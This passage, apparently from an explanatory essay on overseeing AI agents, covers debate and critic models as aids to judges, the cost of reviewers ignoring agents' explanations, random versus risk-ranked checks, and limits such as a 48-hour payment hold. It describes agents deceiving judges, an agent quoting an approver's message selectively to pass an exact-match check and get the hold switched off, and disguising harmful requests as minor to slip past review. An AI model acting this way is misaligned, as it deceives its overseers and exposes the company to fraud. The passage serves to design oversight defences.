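|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts and judges | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts and human judges | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts and judges | 54% | 76% |

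Single advisers could use verified quotations too, so these gains came from adding an opponent. Human advisers even quoted more of the story per round than the two human debaters combined. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

A real quotation can also mislead in simpler ways. If Dana writes "I have not approved switching off the hold", the agent can quote "approved switching off the hold" and pass an exact-match test. Requiring whole sentences would prevent that, but the agent could still quote "You can switch off the hold" and omit Dana's next sentence, "Turn it back on after an hour." An opponent who can read the whole message can quote the missing sentence.

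Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The models they used are long out of date, but the result suggests that it is risky to let a persuasive agent argue for its own request unopposed.

More recent work has clarified when an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles. A critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. On a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally, adding the critic improved judging by 7 to 16 points in three of five model combinations and made no clear difference in the other two.

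The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful combinations, judges treated the objections as evidence instead of claims to check, and did much less checking of their own once a critic joined. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the retailer could easily try the idea. It could give a second model its own access to the job schedule and Dana's messages, ask it for one critique, and have the reviewer check whatever it found.

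*When to Trust Context* (2025) had models debate whether a piece of context was reliable. The models were good at rejecting obviously flawed context but more vulnerable to subtle misinformation, and longer debates could increase the risk that they accepted false context.

How much debate helps also depends on the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports benefits from debate on disputed factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps people but not weaker models. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues, who found improvements only in their most capable combinations.

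### What it costs to ignore context

Explanations clear up many false alarms, so a reviewer who ignores them will stop more honest work. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 unusual actions a year, and 10 of them are harmful.

| | Reviewer ignores context | Reviewer trusts context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 3 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.8% | 2.9% |
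| Share of all verdicts that are right | 95.0% | 98.9% |

The trusting reviewer looks better in the last two rows while letting through seven of the ten harmful actions.

If a person needs half an hour to investigate each flag, ignoring context takes 203 more hours a year and catches six more harmful actions, or about 34 hours for each. At £60 an hour, that is about £2,000 per harmful action. If each of the 400 additional false alarms also delays honest work at a cost of £200, the total is about £15,000 per harmful action. That is worth paying to prevent a £180,000 fraud, but not if the typical harmful action deletes a test file.

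A shortage of staff would reverse the comparison. If people can investigate only 100 randomly chosen flags and let the other flagged actions through, they will catch an average of 1.8 harmful actions when the reviewer ignores context and 2.9 when it trusts context.

As a middle course, the company could verify some of the context before letting actions run. Suppose context clears 406 of the 509 actions that the stricter reviewer would flag, and six of those 406 are harmful. Suppose also that checking the story behind one of the 406 takes half an hour and always exposes a harmful request.

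| Cleared actions checked | Additional hours | Total harmful actions caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| 40 at random | 20 | 3.6 |
| 200 at random | 100 | 6 |
| The 80 with the highest stakes, including five harmful ones | 40 | 8 |
| All 406 | 203 | 9 |

Random checks take about 34 hours per harmful action caught, no matter how many the company does. But checking just 40 actions gives a 47% chance of finding at least one false story, and if the same agent or employee invented all six, finding one may lead to the rest. Random checks also show how common false stories are, which a reviewer needs to know before deciding how much to trust an unverified story.

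Checking the riskiest actions is much more efficient in this example because they include most of the harmful ones. Someone who knew how the company ranked requests would try to make a harmful one look minor, so the company should also check some lower-ranked requests at random. Real checks will also miss some lies, such as a false confirmation from a dishonest approver.

### Limiting what a false story can achieve

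Making an action less dangerous reduces how much the reviewer needs to know about the story. Let *p* be the probability that a request is fraudulent, *L* the loss from approving a fraudulent request, and *D* the cost of refusing an honest one. Approving costs less on average when *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

*p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose refusing an honest payout request would cost £2,000 in late fees, while approving a fraudulent one would lose £180,000. The reviewer should approve only if the chance of fraud is below about 1.1%, and establishing that would take careful verification. If the payout service capped total payments to recently changed accounts at £5,000, the threshold would rise to about 29%. The reviewer could then approve the request despite serious doubts about the outage.

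A limit like this works only if the agent can't change it. It also has to cover all requests together, since 50 requests with a £5,000 limit on each could still lead to a loss of £250,000.

Being able to undo an action lowers *L* in the same way, but the reviewer has to check whether the action's effects can be undone, not just the setting it changed. Someone can switch the hold back on in seconds, but that won't recover a payment already sent to a thief. Nobody can recall leaked customer data either. An effect is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time, which is why a hidden backdoor like the one in xz is so dangerous even though the code is easy to remove.

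The 48-hour hold is a limit of this kind, because it gives the retailer two days to stop a fraudulent payment. While the hold is on, a reviewer can safely approve many of the agent's requests on a plausible explanation. A request to switch off the hold needs much more verification, because granting it would remove the protection that makes those other approvals safe.
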